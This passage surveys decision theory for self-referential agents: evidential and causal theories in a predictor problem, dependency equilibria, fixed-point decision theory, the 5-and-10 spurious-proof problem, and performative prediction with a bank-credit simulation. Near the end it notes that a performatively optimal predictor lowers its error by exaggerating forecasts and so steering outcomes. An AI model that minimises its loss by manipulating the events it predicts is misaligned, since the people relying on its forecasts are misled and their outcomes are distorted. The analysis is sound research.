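An agent with a definite opinion about the forecast therefore has a definite credence in its own act. If it must give up the credence, it must give up the opinion too, and then it can't apply the CDT formula. It knows only that f lies between 0.1 and 0.9, so the value of A could be anywhere from 10 to 90 and the value of B anywhere from 51 to 59. CDT then no longer has several equilibria, but it also gives no recommendation.

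EDT can survive the loss. Rabinowicz points out that an agent might have probabilities for outcomes given its acts without having probabilities for the acts themselves. But he also notes that conditional probabilities in both directions can determine the missing ones. Suppose the agent believes not only that the predictor is right 90% of the time whichever act it does, but also that 90% of forecasts are right whichever act the predictor forecasts. Then

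p = 0.9f + 0.1(1 − f) = 0.1 + 0.8f.

Together with f = 0.1 + 0.8p, this gives p = 0.5. Two ordinary-sounding beliefs about the predictor's accuracy are therefore enough to give the agent a credence about its own act, which is what Spohn and Levi wanted to exclude.

### EDT's one-step answer

An evidential agent doesn't need to exclude its act credence, because the credence makes no difference. If the agent's probability of doing A is p, its probability that it will do A and that the predictor forecast A is 0.9p. Dividing by p gives 0.9 as the probability of that forecast given A, for any p above zero. The same reasoning applies to B for any p below 1, so the values stay at 90 for A and 59 for B. Agents with credences of 0.01 and 0.99 in A both do A, and neither has to deliberate in stages.

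This answer relies on an assumption that Fusco makes explicit in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*. The agent's trust in the predictor must be resilient, meaning it doesn't change when the agent becomes more or less confident that it will do an act. The trust must also hold for each act separately. Suppose nine agents in ten do B, and a lazy predictor always forecasts B. The predictor is right 90% of the time overall, but an agent that does A gets nothing, so EDT recommends B, by 60 to 0. Defenders of metatickles would deny that the assumption holds for an agent with full self-knowledge.

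If the agent is certain that it will do B, calculating the value of A means dividing by zero. Hájek prefers to treat conditional probabilities as basic rather than as ratios, which avoids the problem. The predictor can then be 90% reliable given A even if the agent assigns A zero probability. The agent then values A at 90, so being certain of B is not an equilibrium.

Causal theorists object that EDT treats evidence of an outcome as if it were influence over that outcome. In Fusco's example, owning a Rolex is evidence that you are rich, but buying one makes you poorer. Joyce holds that agents should choose acts that promote good outcomes, even if those acts are evidence of bad outcomes they don't cause. For an agent with a credence of 0.2 in A, the probability that the predictor forecast A is 0.26, so A has a causal value of only 26. The other 64 points of A's evidential value come from what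 doing A would reveal about a forecast that already exists.

The objection is weaker here than in Newcomb's problem. A committed one-boxer still gives up $1,000 by the causal formula, but an agent that has settled on A in the matching-predictor problem finds A better than B by 39 on that formula too. A causal theorist can criticise how the evidential agent came to settle on A, but not its choosing A given the beliefs it now has.

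### Fusco's collapse lemma

A causal agent that looks ahead to what it will believe after acting may end up agreeing with EDT. Fusco's *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* develops a neglected result from Gibbard and Harper's 1978 paper, which stated CDT in terms of counterfactuals. In their version, an agent evaluates an act A using its credence that state S would obtain if it did A, written P(A □→ S). Egan argued that the agent should instead use the credence it would have in this counterfactual after learning that it had done A, written P(A □→ S | A).

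The proof uses one principle about counterfactuals: if the agent does in fact do A, then "S would obtain if I did A" is true exactly when S is true. Among the possibilities in which the agent does A, the counterfactual and S are therefore true in the same ones. It follows that

P(A □→ S | A) = P((A □→ S) & A) / P(A) = P(S & A) / P(A) = P(S | A).

The last term is the probability that EDT uses. In the matching-predictor problem, the agent whose credence in A is 0.2 currently has a credence of 0.26 that it would win 100 if it did A. Conditional on doing A, that credence is 0.9. If the agent evaluates each act by the credences it would have after doing that act, it compares 90 with 59, and its current credence in A does not affect the comparison.

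Gibbard and Harper derived the principle partly from the assumption that, for any A and S, either S would obtain if A happened or S would not obtain if A happened. David Lewis rejected this assumption. If nobody tosses a fair coin, it seems wrong to insist that it would have landed heads if tossed, or that it would have landed tails. Lewis replaced such claims with counterfactuals about chances, such as "if I tossed the coin, the chance of heads would be one half". Fusco proves that the collapse also occurs in Lewis's version, so rejecting the assumption doesn't avoid it.

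On these accounts of counterfactuals, Egan's proposal gives the same recommendations as EDT, including one-boxing. This is awkward for Egan, who wanted a theory that recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem but not shooting in the Murder Lesion. A causal theorist could conclude that Egan's appeal to future beliefs is the familiar evidential argument in a new form. But agents should usually be guided by their better-informed future beliefs, so the causal theorist must explain why they shouldn't be here. Fusco's preferred explanation is that accepting a counterfactual about chances may not be the kind of learning that conditionalisation describes, much as accepting that it *might* rain isn't.

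The lemma applies only when an agent evaluates an act on the supposition that it does that act. To test for ratifiability, the agent must also evaluate the alternative on that supposition, comparing 90 for A with 51 for B, so the lemma doesn't reduce this comparison to EDT. The lemma does apply to the proposal to choose, among the ratifiable acts, the one with the highest value on the supposition that one has chosen it, because those values are the same as EDT's.

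### Several equilibria among evidential agents

EDT gives a single answer in the matching-predictor problem because the problem description fixes the predictor's accuracy. If two evidential agents play each other, each must judge for itself how strongly its act indicates what the other will do, and several such judgments can be self-consistent.

Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, introduced a concept for these cases in order to show how cooperation could be rational in a prisoner's dilemma that the players face only once. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, in *Dependency Equilibria*, a later paper with a longer subtitle, develop the theory. A *dependency equilibrium* is a joint probability distribution over the players' acts in which every act with a positive probability has the highest expected payoff conditional on the player's doing it. If u is a player's payoff, s one of that player's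 acts with positive probability, s′ any alternative and t the acts of the others, then

Σ P(t | s) × u(s, t) ≥ Σ P(t | s′) × u(s′, t).

In a correlated equilibrium, by contrast, both sides of the inequality use P(t | s), so a player who considers switching holds fixed what the others will do. When some acts have zero probability, Spohn and colleagues either define the conditional probabilities through limits or, as Hájek does for a single agent, treat them as basic.

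In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Let r be the probability that the other player cooperates given that you cooperate, and s the probability that the other player cooperates given that you defect. The expected value of cooperating is 2r and that of defecting is 1 + 2s, so the two are equal when r − s = 1/2.

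| Probability that each player cooperates | r | s | Expected payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

Every probability of cooperation between 0 and 1 gives an equilibrium of this kind, with a payoff of 1 plus that probability. The only Nash equilibrium, in which the players' acts are independent, is mutual defection. The definition does not fix the strength of the dependence, r − s. If something else fixed it above 1/2, as the predictor's accuracy is fixed in the matching-predictor problem, both players would cooperate.

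Evidential players can also be stuck in states that causal players would leave. In the game Hi-Lo, two players get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if they choose differently. Both choosing High and both choosing Low are dependency equilibria. So is a state in which each player is certain that the other will do the opposite of her own choice. Both acts are then worth 0, so neither player has a reason to change. A causal player who was going to choose Low, and who expected the other to choose High, would switch to High and get 2. An evidential player would expect to gain nothing by switching, because she would take her switch as evidence that the other will choose Low.

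It is hard to see why two similar players would believe this. Spohn and colleagues trace dependence between players to common causes, such as the long shared career of two criminals questioned separately by the police. A history that made the players alike would give reason to expect them to make the same choice. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which also uses dependency equilibria, allows for a logical dependence without any common cause. Knowing the source of a dependence could therefore rule out some equilibria, but the definition of a dependency equilibrium doesn't require the source to be plausible.

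The same permissiveness limits what the concept explains. In a small ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split $4 either 3 to 1 or evenly. If the other player rejects the offer, both get nothing. The even split is a dependency equilibrium if the proposer believes that making the 3-to-1 offer is evidence that it will be rejected. This fits experiments in which proposers often make roughly fair offers. But Spohn and colleagues acknowledge that in a fuller version of the game, every division is a dependency equilibrium, so the concept allows fair offers but doesn't predict them.

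Spohn and colleagues adapt Skyrms's model of deliberation to players who use conditional probabilities. If deliberation converges, it converges to a dependency equilibrium. Some updating rules adjust each player's probabilities separately and can weaken the dependence between the players' acts during deliberation, so Spohn and colleagues propose a rule that adjusts the probabilities of joint outcomes instead. Each player's state of indecision assigns probabilities to its own acts, which Spohn had called absurd in 1977.

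Spohn and colleagues prove that any outcome at least as good for every player as some dependency equilibrium is itself a dependency equilibrium. Mutual cooperation is therefore a dependency equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, as is both players choosing High in Hi-Lo. A rule requiring players to choose an equilibrium that no other outcome improves on for everyone would select High in Hi-Lo and require cooperation in the symmetric prisoner's dilemma. Spohn and colleagues mention such a rule but don't adopt it, and they leave open how players should select an equilibrium.

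## The view that an agent should choose the best self-consistent belief

Some researchers propose that an agent should choose directly among its equilibria. It should consider every belief that would be correct if the agent held it, work out how well things would go under each, and adopt the belief with the best outcome. The result doesn't depend on a starting act credence, because the agent has no act credence until it has made this choice.

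### Beliefs that affect their own truth

The philosopher Hilary Greaves studied beliefs of this kind in 2013. In one of her cases, Bob is about to jump across a chasm. If he jumps with credence x that he will succeed, his chance of succeeding is x. Greaves asks what credence Bob should have if he cares only about the accuracy of his beliefs.

Her *epistemic decision theory* treats credences as options and accuracy as the payoff. One standard measure of inaccuracy is the squared difference between a credence and the truth, where a true proposition counts as 1 and a false one as 0. If Bob's credence that he will succeed is x, his expected error is x(1 − x). This is 0.25 at even odds and zero if he is certain that he will succeed or certain that he will fall, so the two certainties do equally well. A version based on Arntzenius's theory is even more permissive. Bob compares all credences using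 the probability of success he currently accepts, adjusts, and repeats until he has no reason to change. Whatever his credence, he expects no other to have a lower error, so every credence is an equilibrium.

Accuracy can also favour a belief that contradicts the evidence. In another of Greaves's cases, Charlie has conclusive evidence that a colleague embezzled money. The colleague, who predicts her beliefs very reliably, may have scrambled some files that she has since read. If he predicted that she would have credence x in his guilt, the chance that he scrambled them is x. If he did, each statement in the files is as likely to be false as true.

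Suppose there are ten statements and his predictions are perfect. If Charlie is certain of his guilt, she should have a credence of 0.5 in each statement, for a total expected error of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she is certain of his innocence, she can trust the files completely, and her only error is 1, about his guilt. Her beliefs are therefore more accurate overall if she denies his guilt, the one thing she knows. A causal version of the theory avoids this result because the files are already either intact or scrambled. But it would lead to the same bad result if the scrambling came later and depended on what she actually believed.

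### Fixed-point decision theory

Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, developed a theory in which an agent uses its practical goals to choose among self-consistent beliefs. In *When wishful thinking works*, AlexMennen (2018) credits the idea to Scott Garrabrant and illustrates it with a pill that you know is a placebo but that will cure you if you believe it will. You may as well believe it, since you will then be right and get better. In *FixDT*, short for "fixed-point decision theory", Demski (2023) sets out a fuller theory and credits it mainly to Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and several others.

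An agent in standard decision theory starts with a probability distribution. Demski objects that it is then already stuck, since it either happened to start with the helpful belief or didn't. An agent in FixDT starts instead with a map b from probability distributions to probability distributions. If p is a distribution the agent might adopt, b(p) is the one that would be correct if it did. The agent must meet two constraints:

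- *Epistemic constraint*: it settles on a fixed point of the map, a distribution p for which b(p) = p.
- *Instrumental constraint*: among the fixed points, it settles on the one with the highest expected utility.

For Bob, b(x) = x, so every credence is a fixed point. If he is going to jump and wants to live, he should be certain that he will succeed. Charlie has only one option, because her evidence shows that the colleague is guilty whatever she believes. For her, b always returns a probability of 1 for his guilt, so she can't deny it to improve her other beliefs. When an agent's beliefs don't affect the facts, b always returns the same distribution, and the agent adopts it.

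As with public forecasts, there may be no fixed point if b is discontinuous. For example, no credence is correct for the statement X, "my probability for X is below one half". Demski therefore requires b to be continuous, which he justifies as a limit on the agent's self-knowledge. An agent that can't detect its own credence exactly might treat the probability of X as falling steadily from 1 to 0 as its credence rises from 0.49 to 0.51. It can then settle on 0.5. Another option is to randomise at the jump, as researchers do with reflective oracles, which are idealised devices that answer questions about programs that consult them.

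This view allows only fixed points, even though other beliefs can give an agent a better chance of success. Suppose an athlete with a credence of x in winning has a chance of 0.2 + 0.5x. The only fixed point is 0.4, but if she were certain of winning, her chance would be 0.7. AlexMennen argues that an agent can't adopt a belief just because holding it would improve her chances. If the athlete chose certainty because it would give her a 70% chance, she would actually expect to win with probability 0.7. Her chance would then be 0.55, and if she took that into account, it would fall to 0.475 and continue towards 0.4. This argument is convincing for an agent whose plans and confidence draw on the same credence, but less so for people, who may be able to feel more confident than their own calculations justify.

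The theory also selects among equilibria in some games. If one player makes the best reply to whatever the second will do, and the second knows this, the second can choose the fixed point it likes best. In that position, Ann, who prefers Indian food, would get to eat it with Bob. If both players choose fixed points, AlexMennen finds it unclear what happens, since each would have to know how the other would respond to a change.

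### Actions as self-fulfilling beliefs

An agent that chose its beliefs would still have to decide what to do. Demski removes this second decision by treating an action as a belief that comes true because the agent holds it. His example is a robot with a motor that responds directly to the robot's credence that the motor will turn on. The robot needs no list of possible actions, because its actions are whatever parts of the world respond to its credences.

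Demski considers two ways to connect the motor. In both, credences of 0, 0.5 and 1 are fixed points. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher who commented on the proposal, gives formulas with the right shapes. If x is the robot's credence, the motor turns on with probability

f(x) = 1/2 + 1/2 × ∛(2x − 1)

under the first wiring, and with probability

g(x) = 1/2 + 1/2 × (2x − 1)³

under the second.

| Robot's credence that the motor will turn on | Actual probability, first wiring | Actual probability, second wiring |
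|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.036 | 0.244 |
| 0.4 | 0.208 | 0.496 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.792 | 0.504 |
| 0.9 | 0.964 | 0.756 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the first wiring, a robot that starts at 0.6 and keeps correcting its credence to match the actual probability moves to 0.792, 0.918 and 0.971. The fixed points at 0 and 1 therefore attract nearby credences, and the one at 0.5 repels them. Under the second wiring, a robot that starts at 0.9 moves to 0.756, 0.567 and 0.501, so 0.5 attracts nearby credences, while 0 and 1 repel them. Under FixDT, a robot that wants the motor on should be certain in both cases that it will turn on.

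FixDT also gives simple advice in the matching-predictor problem. Suppose the agent does A with exactly the probability it assigns to A, so that every credence in A is a fixed point. The expected payoff is then 90 if the agent is certain of A, 59 if it is certain of B, and somewhere in between for every other credence. The agent therefore chooses to be certain of A. By the same reasoning, it takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

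EDT makes the same recommendations, and a causal theorist can again object that the forecast already exists. Demski leaves open whether b must describe what the agent's beliefs cause. If it must, the probability that the predictor forecast A stays at some value m whatever the agent decides to believe, and the agent does A only if m is above 6/11. FixDT doesn't determine m, so the agent's choice again depends on its starting opinion. FixDT is more persuasive for Bob and the robot, whose beliefs do cause the outcomes.

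### Learning which beliefs are self-fulfilling

A robot with the right map can select the right fixed point, but someone has to provide the map or the robot has to learn it. Demski wants the robot to discover for itself that the motor responds to its credences, but doubts that it can in general. The robot observes only whether the motor turned on, not the probabilities that its credences produce.

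Demski imagines a robot that combines several weighted hypotheses about the map and settles on a fixed point of the combination. The robot can then reward the hypotheses that pulled its credence towards what happened and penalise those that pulled it away. But a hypothesis that agrees with the chosen credence doesn't pull it either way, so it is neither rewarded nor penalised, however wrong it is about the map at other credences.

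This allows a false hypothesis to remove a good fixed point without ever losing credit. Suppose a robot with the first wiring wants its motor on. One of its hypotheses is the truth, f(x). The other holds that the actual probability is always half the robot's credence, x/2. If the false hypothesis has weight v, the robot must find a credence for which

x = (1 − v) × f(x) + v × x/2.

A credence of 0 always satisfies this equation, and if v is above 0.4, it is the only credence that does. The robot then becomes certain that the motor will stay off, and it does stay off. Both hypotheses predicted this, so neither loses weight, and the robot never learns that it could have turned the motor on.

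If v is 0.2, the robot can settle on a credence of about 0.83. The motor then turns on 94% of the time, but the probability would be 42% under the false hypothesis, so that hypothesis soon loses weight. The outcome therefore depends on whether v starts above or below 0.4. FixDT removed the influence of the starting act credence, but the starting weights of the hypotheses can influence the outcome in a similar way.

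Demski is more optimistic about attracting fixed points. A robot with the first wiring and a credence of 0.9 sees the motor turn on 96% of the time, so hypotheses that pull its credence towards 1 gain weight on average. Near a repelling point, the evidence has the opposite effect. If the robot aims for 0.5 but ends up at 0.51, the motor turns on 64% of the time, and hypotheses that pull back towards 0.5 lose weight. This is disappointing for a theory about choosing the best fixed point, because the evidence may push the agent away from an excellent point and towards a terrible one.

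Any agent can miss the benefits of something it never tries, and Demski accepted in discussion that this is part of the difficulty. But experimenting is harder for an agent that obeys the epistemic constraint. It is allowed to adopt only beliefs that it already thinks are self-consistent, so its experiments can't confirm a fixed point that it had ruled out.

Kosoy saw nothing wrong with limiting the agent to attracting points, and sketched how it could then learn what it controls. In her example, an agent observes two systems, each in one of two positions at every step. It controls one through its credences, according to the formula f, and the other behaves like a fair coin. The agent doesn't know which is which, so it begins with equal weight on both hypotheses.

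Let w be the weight on the hypothesis that it controls the first system. Its credence that this system will be in a given position has attracting fixed points at

1/2 ± 1/2 × w^(3/2).

At w = 0.5, the agent can choose a credence of 0.68 in the position it prefers. If it controls the system, that position comes up 85% of the time, while the other system still behaves like a fair coin. This evidence raises w. At w = 0.9 the agent can choose a credence of 0.93, and at w = 0.99 it can choose 0.99, so it gradually gains full control. With the formula g, one half is the only fixed point for any w below 1, so the agent has no other credence to choose.

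The sketch shows that an agent can learn to act this way, but it includes only two hypotheses, and the agent controls something under both. It doesn't include a hypothesis like x/2, which can keep an agent from testing its control at all.

### Making good beliefs easier to reach

If only attracting fixed points are learnable, a designer could try to make the good ones attracting. Demski considers borrowing from *active inference*, a theory that the brain moves the body by predicting its movements, with a bias towards success. The robot's motor could take the robot's credences, shift them towards better outcomes and act on the result. Only good actions would then be fixed points. But the motor would need information about which outcomes are better, and Demski points out that it might as well calculate the best action from the robot's beliefs, as in ordinary decision theory.

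An agent could instead bias its beliefs. Demski illustrates this with a news network that forecasts bank runs and knows that its forecasts affect them. Among the forecasts that would come true, it always publishes the one with the fewest runs. But the actual number is on average 5% higher than the forecast, so honest reporters keep revising their forecasts upwards and the runs increase. The executives propose publishing numbers 10% below the honest forecast. Demski objects that these numbers are no longer really probabilities, and that viewers who notice the bias can add the 10% back.

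In June 2026, Richard Ngo described *belief webs*, a more gradual way to use the same idea. He models an agent as a network of beliefs, each consistent with its neighbours but not necessarily with all the others. Like Demski, he treats an action as a self-fulfilling belief, and *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, written under his mentorship, applies a similar view to language models. But Ngo rejects FixDT's final step, in which the agent must find and compare every fixed point.

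Ngo's example is a runner with these beliefs about a race next month:

- The probability of winning after training this month is 0.36.
- The probability of winning without training is 0.04.
- The probability of training is 0.25.

The probability of winning is therefore 0.25 × 0.36 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.12. In active inference, the runner would represent the goal of winning as an artificially high credence in winning. If this credence is fixed at 0.28 and the two conditional probabilities stay the same, the credence in training must rise to 0.75. Since that credence is self-fulfilling, the runner becomes more likely to train.

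This moves the runner in the right direction, but Ngo sees two faults. First, someone who wants to win should be certain to train, and the figure of 0.75 comes only from the arbitrary choice of 0.28. Second, if the credence in winning is fixed above 0.36, no amount of training would justify it, so the runner would have to distort some other belief, such as one about how much training helps.

Ngo therefore replaces the fixed credence with a small upward pull on it, which he calls a *drive*. He calls the evidence that holds other beliefs in place *anchors*. The two conditional probabilities hardly move, because the runner has evidence for them. The credence in training has no such anchor, since any value would prove correct, so even a slight pull can raise it almost to 1. The credence in winning then rises to about 0.36, which is accurate. Ngo defines a fully rational agent as the limiting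 case in which the drives are arbitrarily weak compared with the evidence, so that they determine what the agent does without distorting its other beliefs. He credits a version of this idea to the researcher known as Davidad.

Small pulls may not lead to the best equilibrium. Ngo worries that a belief web could get stuck in a poor one, because it can't jump to a distant fixed point as FixDT can. A variant of the matching-predictor problem shows how this could happen. Suppose the forecast depends only on the agent's credence p in doing A, and the agent then does A with probability p by a process the predictor can't foresee. The expected payoff is

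p × (10 + 80p) + (1 − p) × (59 − 8p) = 59 − 57p + 88p².

This falls from 59 at p = 0 to about 49.8 at p = 0.32, then rises to 90 at p = 1. An agent that starts at p = 0.2 and is weakly pulled towards higher payoffs therefore becomes certain of B, though an agent that compared all the credences would choose certainty of A. With the original predictor, who is right 90% of the time about the act itself, the expected payoff is 59 + 31p and the pull always leads to A.

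Ngo tentatively suggests that a belief web could escape a poor equilibrium by exploring a hypothetical without interference from its present beliefs, then gradually shifting towards it. He doesn't explain how this would work, and notes that belief webs seem to follow EDT, under which it is hard to keep hypotheticals separate from what an agent already believes.

### The 5-and-10 problem

An agent that knows too much about itself may have trouble with hypotheticals, even when the choice is trivial. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. The agent is a program that knows its own code and the code of its environment, which pays out whatever the agent takes.

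The agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y". It takes $5 if it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, and $10 otherwise. Demski and Garrabrant show that if the agent searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes $5, although one would expect it to find none.

The explanation is *Löb's theorem*, a result in mathematical logic from 1955. If a formal system can prove that "P is provable" implies P, then it can prove P. Let P be the statement "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0". The argument has four steps:

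1. Suppose that P is provable. The agent will eventually find the proof and take $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent gets $5.
3. The second half is also true. In logic, "if C, then D" counts as true whenever C is false, and the agent doesn't take $10.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's formal system can carry out this reasoning itself, and by Löb's theorem it can therefore prove P.

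The agent finds the proof and takes $5. It has made no logical error, and P is true, but only because the agent acted on it. Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. Further reasoning doesn't help, because it only confirms that the agent takes $5.

*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) gives an early formal example of the problem and credits Benja Fallenstein with noticing it first. Slepnev's agent receives its proofs from a separate program and acts on any valid proof that some action is best. The program can supply a valid proof that leads the agent to choose 5 over 10. Slepnev adds that this could also happen by accident. If the payoff of the better action takes a long time to compute, a non-spurious proof about it will be long too, while a spurious proof can skip the computation. An agent that looks for short proofs first may then find the spurious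 one first.

Like the robot that never turns on its motor, the proof-searching agent holds a pessimistic belief about an act and never does anything to refute it. But the robot could have selected a different fixed point if its hypotheses had allowed one, whereas the proof-searching agent accepts whatever it proves. *On decision-prediction fixed points*, a short informal post, applies the theorem to self-fulfilling beliefs in general. If an agent believes that X is true whenever it believes X, it must eventually believe X. This can hold for many beliefs, some of them contradictory, so the post concludes that the agent's real decision is which of them to adopt while it still can.

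### Repairs to the 5-and-10 problem

Demski and Garrabrant argue that an obvious repair, making the agent slightly unsure of its action, often fails. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the 5-and-10 problem can still find a spurious proof about the 95% case. The uncertainty may also be of the wrong kind. They imagine an agent that always takes the left path and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be disastrous because its mind would be damaged, and if that is why it always goes left, it has made a mistake.

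Gurkenglas, commenting on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), proposed a more careful version. The agent gives each action at least an infinitesimal probability ε and looks for a proof of how its payoff depends on the probabilities it chooses. If it accepted the spurious statement that taking $10 yields nothing, it would take $5 with probability 1 − ε and expect 5 − 5ε. It would actually get 5 + 5ε, so the statement would be false and the argument from Löb's theorem would fail.

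Garrabrant replied that this works only because the agent treats its own action separately from everything else. Suppose it has a twin with the same code, and both get nothing unless they act alike. The agent doesn't rely on proofs about its own action, but it can still find a spurious proof that the twin takes $5, which makes taking $5 look best. Gurkenglas answered that the twin would have its own infinitesimal chance of acting differently, so the agent couldn't prove what the twin will do.

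Vladimir Nesov proposed a repair called "playing chicken with the universe". Before considering any payoffs, the agent checks whether it can prove that it won't take some action. If it can, it takes that action at once. The proof's conclusion would then be false, and since a sound system proves no falsehoods, no such proof exists. The agent therefore can't rule out any action in advance, which blocks the step that made a statement about $10 true for no good reason.

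In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) proved that something like this is unavoidable for one class of agents. These agents can find out whether any given statement is provable, and test the possible payoffs of each action in a fixed order. An agent that first tests whether taking the $10 yields nothing and whether taking the $5 yields $5 will take the $5. Benson-Tilsen showed that the only order that guarantees the best action in every such problem is to test the highest possible payoff first for every action. This has the same effect as playing chicken. If the agent could prove that it wouldn't take an action, it could also prove that the action would yield the highest payoff, so it would take an action it had proved it wouldn't take.

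Benson-Tilsen objects to this repair because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its code would keep the rule. The rule doesn't carry over easily to agents that use probabilities, because an agent that always takes any action to which it assigns probability zero may end up assigning that action an infinitesimal probability instead. *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* instead attributes the problem to letting an agent infer an action's value from the fact that it chose the action. This diagnosis of the spurious proof is plausible, but it also rules out the evidence EDT relies on in the matching-predictor problem.

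The problem can also arise without formal proofs. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes a version for a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements through a simulated betting market. A trader with most of the market's wealth bets that the agent will do badly if it takes $10. The agent therefore takes $5, and the bet is called off because it applied only if the agent took $10. The trader loses nothing and can make the same bet in the next round.

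A common remedy is to make the agent explore by occasionally taking each action at random. The trader then loses money whenever the agent tries the $10, and the agent learns to take it nearly every time. But exploring can be disastrous if some actions are irreversible. An action can also have different consequences when taken at random than when taken as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer is an extremely good judge of character. The interviewer might not foresee a single random theft, so stealing could look profitable as an experiment, but the interviewer would reject an applicant whose regular policy was to steal.

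Exploration has a similar weakness in the matching-predictor problem. Suppose the predictor forecasts the agent's usual act with 90% accuracy but can't foresee its experiments. Whether the agent usually does A or B, it then gets less on average when it tries the other act. It learns the correct payoff of a one-off change and concludes that it should continue as before.

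## Performative prediction: retraining a model that changes its own data

An agent that sees only the results of its usual policy can keep confirming a belief that another policy would have refuted. Organisations that use machine learning have the same problem. If a bank's model rates an applicant as risky, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank then trains its next model on the result.

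In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a general theory of such loops. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the predicted outcome. This influence can make the prediction more or less accurate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that recommending a video makes people more likely to watch it, while forecasting light traffic on a road draws drivers onto it. In both cases the prediction causes the outcome to change, whereas an agent's choice is only evidence of what the matching predictor forecast. EDT and CDT therefore have no reason to disagree about the value of deploying a model, but there can still be several equilibria.

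### Stable models and optimal models

A model has adjustable parameters, written θ. The *distribution map* D gives, for each θ, the distribution of data that appears once someone deploys the model with those parameters. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a data point z. The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

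A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces. That is, θ* is stable if it minimises

E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ*).

The test for stability holds the data fixed while θ varies. Stability therefore closely resembles ratifiability, because a stable model is still the best choice on the supposition that it is the one in use. Optimality instead compares models by evaluating each on the data that its own use produces.

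Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A clue X is either +1 or −1, and the model forecasts heads with probability 1/2 + θX. The true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX, so when ε is positive, a higher forecast makes heads more likely. The stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε). The two models compare as follows when μ = ε = 0.2 and X = +1.

| Model | θ | Forecast of heads | True probability of heads | Mean squared error |
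|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The stable model is exactly right, but the optimal model has lower error even though it exaggerates the coin's bias. The exaggeration makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. A predictor that minimises performative risk can therefore lower its error by influencing events, as well as by modelling them accurately.

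### When retraining converges

Organisations usually respond to shifting data by retraining. They fit a new model to the latest data, deploy it, and repeat. Stable models are the fixed points of this process. In the coin example, each round replaces θ with 0.2 + 0.2θ, so if θ starts at 0, it moves to 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on, approaching the stable value of 0.25.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges under a condition on three constants:

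- *Sensitivity*, ε: changing the parameters by a distance d shifts the data by at most εd. They measure the shift by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance over which one would have to move the data points of one distribution to obtain the other.
- *Smoothness*, β: shifting a data point by a distance d changes the gradient of the loss by at most βd. The gradient is the slope with respect to the parameters, and the theorem puts the same limit on its response to a change in the parameters.
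- *Strong convexity*, γ: as a function of the parameters, the loss curves upwards everywhere with a curvature of at least γ.

If ε < γ/β, repeated retraining converges to the same stable model from any starting model. Two models a distance d apart produce data that differ by at most εd, so the gradients of the loss on the two datasets differ by at most βεd. Since the loss has a curvature of at least γ, the models that minimize the loss on each dataset are at most βεd/γ apart. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ, which is below 1. If εβ/γ is one half, ten rounds bring a model at least a thousand times closer to the stable one.

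The bound is tight, meaning that no larger limit on ε would guarantee convergence. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) describe a case in which the data have mean εθ and the loss is half the squared error, so β and γ are both 1. Each round of retraining replaces θ with εθ. The parameter therefore shrinks toward zero when ε = 0.9 and grows without limit when ε = 1.1, while every model is stable when ε is exactly 1.

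Strong convexity is just as necessary. Suppose θ must lie between −1 and 1, the loss is yθ, and deployment sets the outcome y to ε times the deployed parameter. The loss is then linear in θ, so the best fit is −1 when the deployed parameter is positive and 1 when it is negative. Retraining from any nonzero start therefore alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is, even though 0 is stable.

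If the outcome changes abruptly with the forecast, there may be no fixed point, as in Death in Damascus. Suppose the outcome is 1 if the forecast is at most one half and 0 if it is higher. Retraining on squared error then makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Such jumps occur in practice. Schools in Wisconsin help pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence that the actual chance jumps at that cutoff.

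### The credit-scoring simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining in a simulation of a bank. They used a public credit-scoring data set with records of 18,357 people, about 45% of whom had defaulted. Each record had ten features, and the simulation let people manipulate three of them: how much of their credit they used, how many credit lines they had open, and how many real-estate loans they had. The bank fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. Each person then shifted each of the three features by −ε times the weight the model gave it, which made them look less risky but did not change whether they defaulted.

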